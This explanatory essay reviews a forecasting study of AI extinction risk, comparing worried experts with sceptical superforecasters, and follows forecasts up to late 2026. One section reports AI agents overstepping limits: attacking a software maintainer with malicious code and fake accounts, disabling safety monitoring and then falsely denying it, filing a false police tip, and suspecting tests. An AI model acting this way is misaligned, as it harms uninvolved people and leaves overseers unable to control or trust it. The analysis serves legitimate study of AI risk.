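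So even the best question they found would resolve very little of the disagreement, and most of the expected agreement comes from worried people lowering their estimates if nothing alarming happens. Other sceptics would have reacted more strongly to the finding than the one in that pair. The median sceptic would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, but gave the finding only a 1% chance.

The small effect on sceptics is partly due to arithmetic. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently believe they are more than 10% likely to raise that estimate to 1% later, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

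How much people expect an event to change their own minds is also a poor measure of what an outsider should learn from it. The median worried participant gave the METR finding a 25% chance, while the median sceptic gave it 1%. If it happened, an outsider could treat it as 25 to 1 evidence that the worried group better understood where AI was heading by 2030. If it didn't, the evidence would favour the sceptics by only 1.3 to 1. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far either result should affect trust in a group's forecasts for 2100.

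Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median person in each group would not change their estimate if the US economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, or if the US government required companies to test AI systems before release. Most questions about what AI can do also had small effects on their estimates. The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the worried group gave it 10%, but neither group treated solving them as a sign of much greater danger.

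Of the questions resolving by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like them would change their minds. Worried participants would lower their median estimate to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs by 2030, but the median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate. Two of the five, Paul Christiano and Neel Nanda, publicly warned of serious danger in September 2026, so such a change doesn't look close. Sceptics would learn most if the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament reached 5% for extinction by AI. Participants probably wouldn't simply copy their peers, but would expect that people whose judgement they trusted had changed their minds because of new evidence.

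Answers to these hypothetical questions can be unstable. After about ten minutes' thought, the median worried participant said that two AI-caused disasters with large and growing death tolls would raise the chance of an existential catastrophe to 37%. When the organisers asked people to spend an hour on a version of the same question, the answer was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Some people may have thought mainly about how dangerous the AI would have to be, and others about how strongly governments would react.

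### Why the two groups still disagreed

Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well by the end, and the median sceptic had put in 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median worried participant. The disagreement also wasn't mainly about whether a few people would survive. When the organisers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the worried group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

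The groups disagreed most about AI systems killing everyone without a human intending it. The worried group's median forecast was a 12% chance of AI causing extinction on purpose by 2100, and the sceptical group's was 0.02%. For AI causing extinction by accident, the medians were 3% and 0.01%. The groups were much closer on people using AI to cause extinction, with medians of 0.5% and 0.03%.

The groups' forecasts were closer when the organisers extended the time limit to a thousand years and widened the outcome to a set of severe harms: extinction through AI, a halving of the world population, or a collapse in human well-being, with people rating their lives below 4 out of 10 on average.

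| When severe harm from AI happens | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

These are medians, so the rows for separate periods do not have to add up to the last one. The 30% and 40% aren't estimates of extinction, because people could survive two of the three harms. But they show that many sceptics were not confident that AI would stay harmless. These sceptics expected more of the danger to come later, when today's forecasters will no longer be alive to learn the result.

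The two groups also differed on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics answering "never". Most sceptics expected AI to surpass people at nearly all mental work by 2100, but they doubted that this would be enough for AI to take over that role, because some important tasks might still need people, robots might lag behind, and society might choose not to use the systems widely. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely by 2100, compared with 4% in the worried group.

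Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining dispute to how long AI will take to surpass people in everything that matters, how often AI systems will develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. A disagreement about evidence underlies all four. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. Worried participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, and thought theory was unavoidable for something so new. Both groups believed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out humanity or that humanity would survive alongside something cleverer.

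Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary drew opposite lessons from this. One suggested that worried people rely on theory because the event they fear has no precedent, not necessarily because they favor theory in general. Another replied that complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade forecasters with good records is a strong sign that this one is too. But those forecasters had done worse than the experts at predicting AI, which makes the reply less convincing.

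### How newer forecasts have fared

People who expect rapid progress have had mixed results too. Epoch AI scored the 2025 predictions that AI Digest had collected from 421 people, most of whom took the risk of an AI disaster seriously. Their median prediction for the best AI score on a difficult mathematics benchmark was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They overestimated AI's score on a set of software problems (88% predicted, 80.9% actual) and underestimated it on cybersecurity competitions (62% predicted, 82% actual).

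They did worse at predicting effects outside the benchmarks. They expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the total was $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "high", and it did. But they overestimated public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. Respondents who expected AI to surpass people at everything by 2030 scored no better than those who expected it later.

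The monthly panel raised its estimate of AI's impact by a fairly small amount. Between the summer of 2025 and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute twice asked the panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. It is unknown whether the superforecasters and experts have also moved closer on extinction.

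The panel also predicted METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon depends heavily on that rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) records that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%.

The panel forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth the median expert had expected that year occurred within three weeks. The median superforecaster expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, and the median expert expected this in 2030.

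METR's latest headline figure can't be compared with those forecasts because it uses 50% success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure can fairly be compared with a January forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who predicted 24 hours at 50% success by the end of 2026. By March, she thought this was much too low because a new model had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Her original forecast now looks close, although METR has since added harder tasks, so the two measurements aren't exactly alike.

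Even if the 80% horizon doubled at half the pace METR reports, it would grow from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours by about March 2027, well ahead of both groups' median forecasts.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples also don't represent equal progress. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

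Good performance on checkable tasks may also be weak evidence of ability on messier work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's own newer tests, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff found none of them useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds recent acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

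Even forecasters known for expecting fast progress have found it faster than they expected. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. They now expect AI to replace human researchers at a leading company sometime in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

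Sceptics who doubted that AI would become powerful this century therefore have a considerably weaker case. The case of those who expected powerful AI but thought people would keep control of it has weakened much less, and the behaviour of AI agents is better evidence for judging it than their test scores.

### When AI agents broke their limits

In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and cyber safeguards off, and says no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person with no part in the test, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful.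 Newer Claude models attacked less often, but more often said that they were being tested.

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). OpenAI suggested that the agents might just have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

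Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers a wider set of cases, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. In one case, a model submitted a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

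Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view can read all this as engineering working as it should. The agents did little damage, people found out, and at least one company changed its procedures. The worst conduct came in a test with safeguards switched off. The agents also seem to have been overdoing tasks people gave them, not trying to take over the world.

Someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's view can object that a model could describe an attack as harmful and still carry it out, which weakens the reassurance Thorstad drew from GPT-4o's refusal to infect everyone with tumours. Agents that interfere with monitoring could also hide the mistakes people are supposed to learn from. If newer models behave better partly because they suspect they are being tested, their improvement may not carry over to real use.

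The 2023 study offers a way to judge how surprising such conduct is. Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether, by 2030, developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it showed "power-seeking behavior". Behavior that would count included hacking, manipulating people into acting on the system's behalf, and getting around developers' attempts to restrain it. The 2026 cases resemble several of these, but suspending internet access falls short of disabling or destroying a model.

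The median worried participant gave the whole event a 30% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 5%. If it happened, it would favour the worried group's expectations by six to one, but the median sceptic would still put the chance of an existential catastrophe at only 0.2%. The incidents are good evidence against the view that AI systems would reliably stay within limits they understood. They are much weaker evidence that a system would try to take over, and even weaker evidence that it would kill everyone if it succeeded.

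### Observations that should change an estimate

The percentages below are the 2023 study's median estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if each observation came true. The starting medians were 25% for worried participants and 0.1% for sceptics. Slightly different people answered each question, so small changes mean little. The last two rows have no figures because they are based on evidence from 2026.

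| Observation by 2030 | Effect on the estimate, and by whose reasoning | Worried | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Raises it for sceptics; worried participants disagree about the direction | 25% | 1% |
| Evaluators reach no such conclusion | Lowers it for worried participants | 23% | 0.1% |
| AI needs a hundred times less computing power for the same result, within a month | Raises it for both | 32% | 0.3% |
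| AI causes two disasters with large and growing death tolls | Raises it for sceptics; worried participants disagree about the direction | 17% | 1.3% |
| AI, acting by itself, changes the result of a democratic election | Raises it for sceptics | 20% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | Raises it, mainly for worried participants | 40% | 0.2% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | Raises it, mainly for sceptics | 28% | 1% |
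| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | Lowers it for worried participants | 6% | 0.1% |
| Most people who have studied alignment carefully accept a theoretical solution | Lowers it for worried participants | 2% | 0.1% |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | Lowers it for both | 10% | 0.05% |
| AI completes messy real-world projects as reliably as benchmark tasks | Raises it for sceptics who doubt that AI will become powerful enough | – | – |
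| Agents rarely break limits, even when they show no sign of suspecting a test | Lowers it for both, though less for anyone who expects AI to hide its suspicions | – | – |
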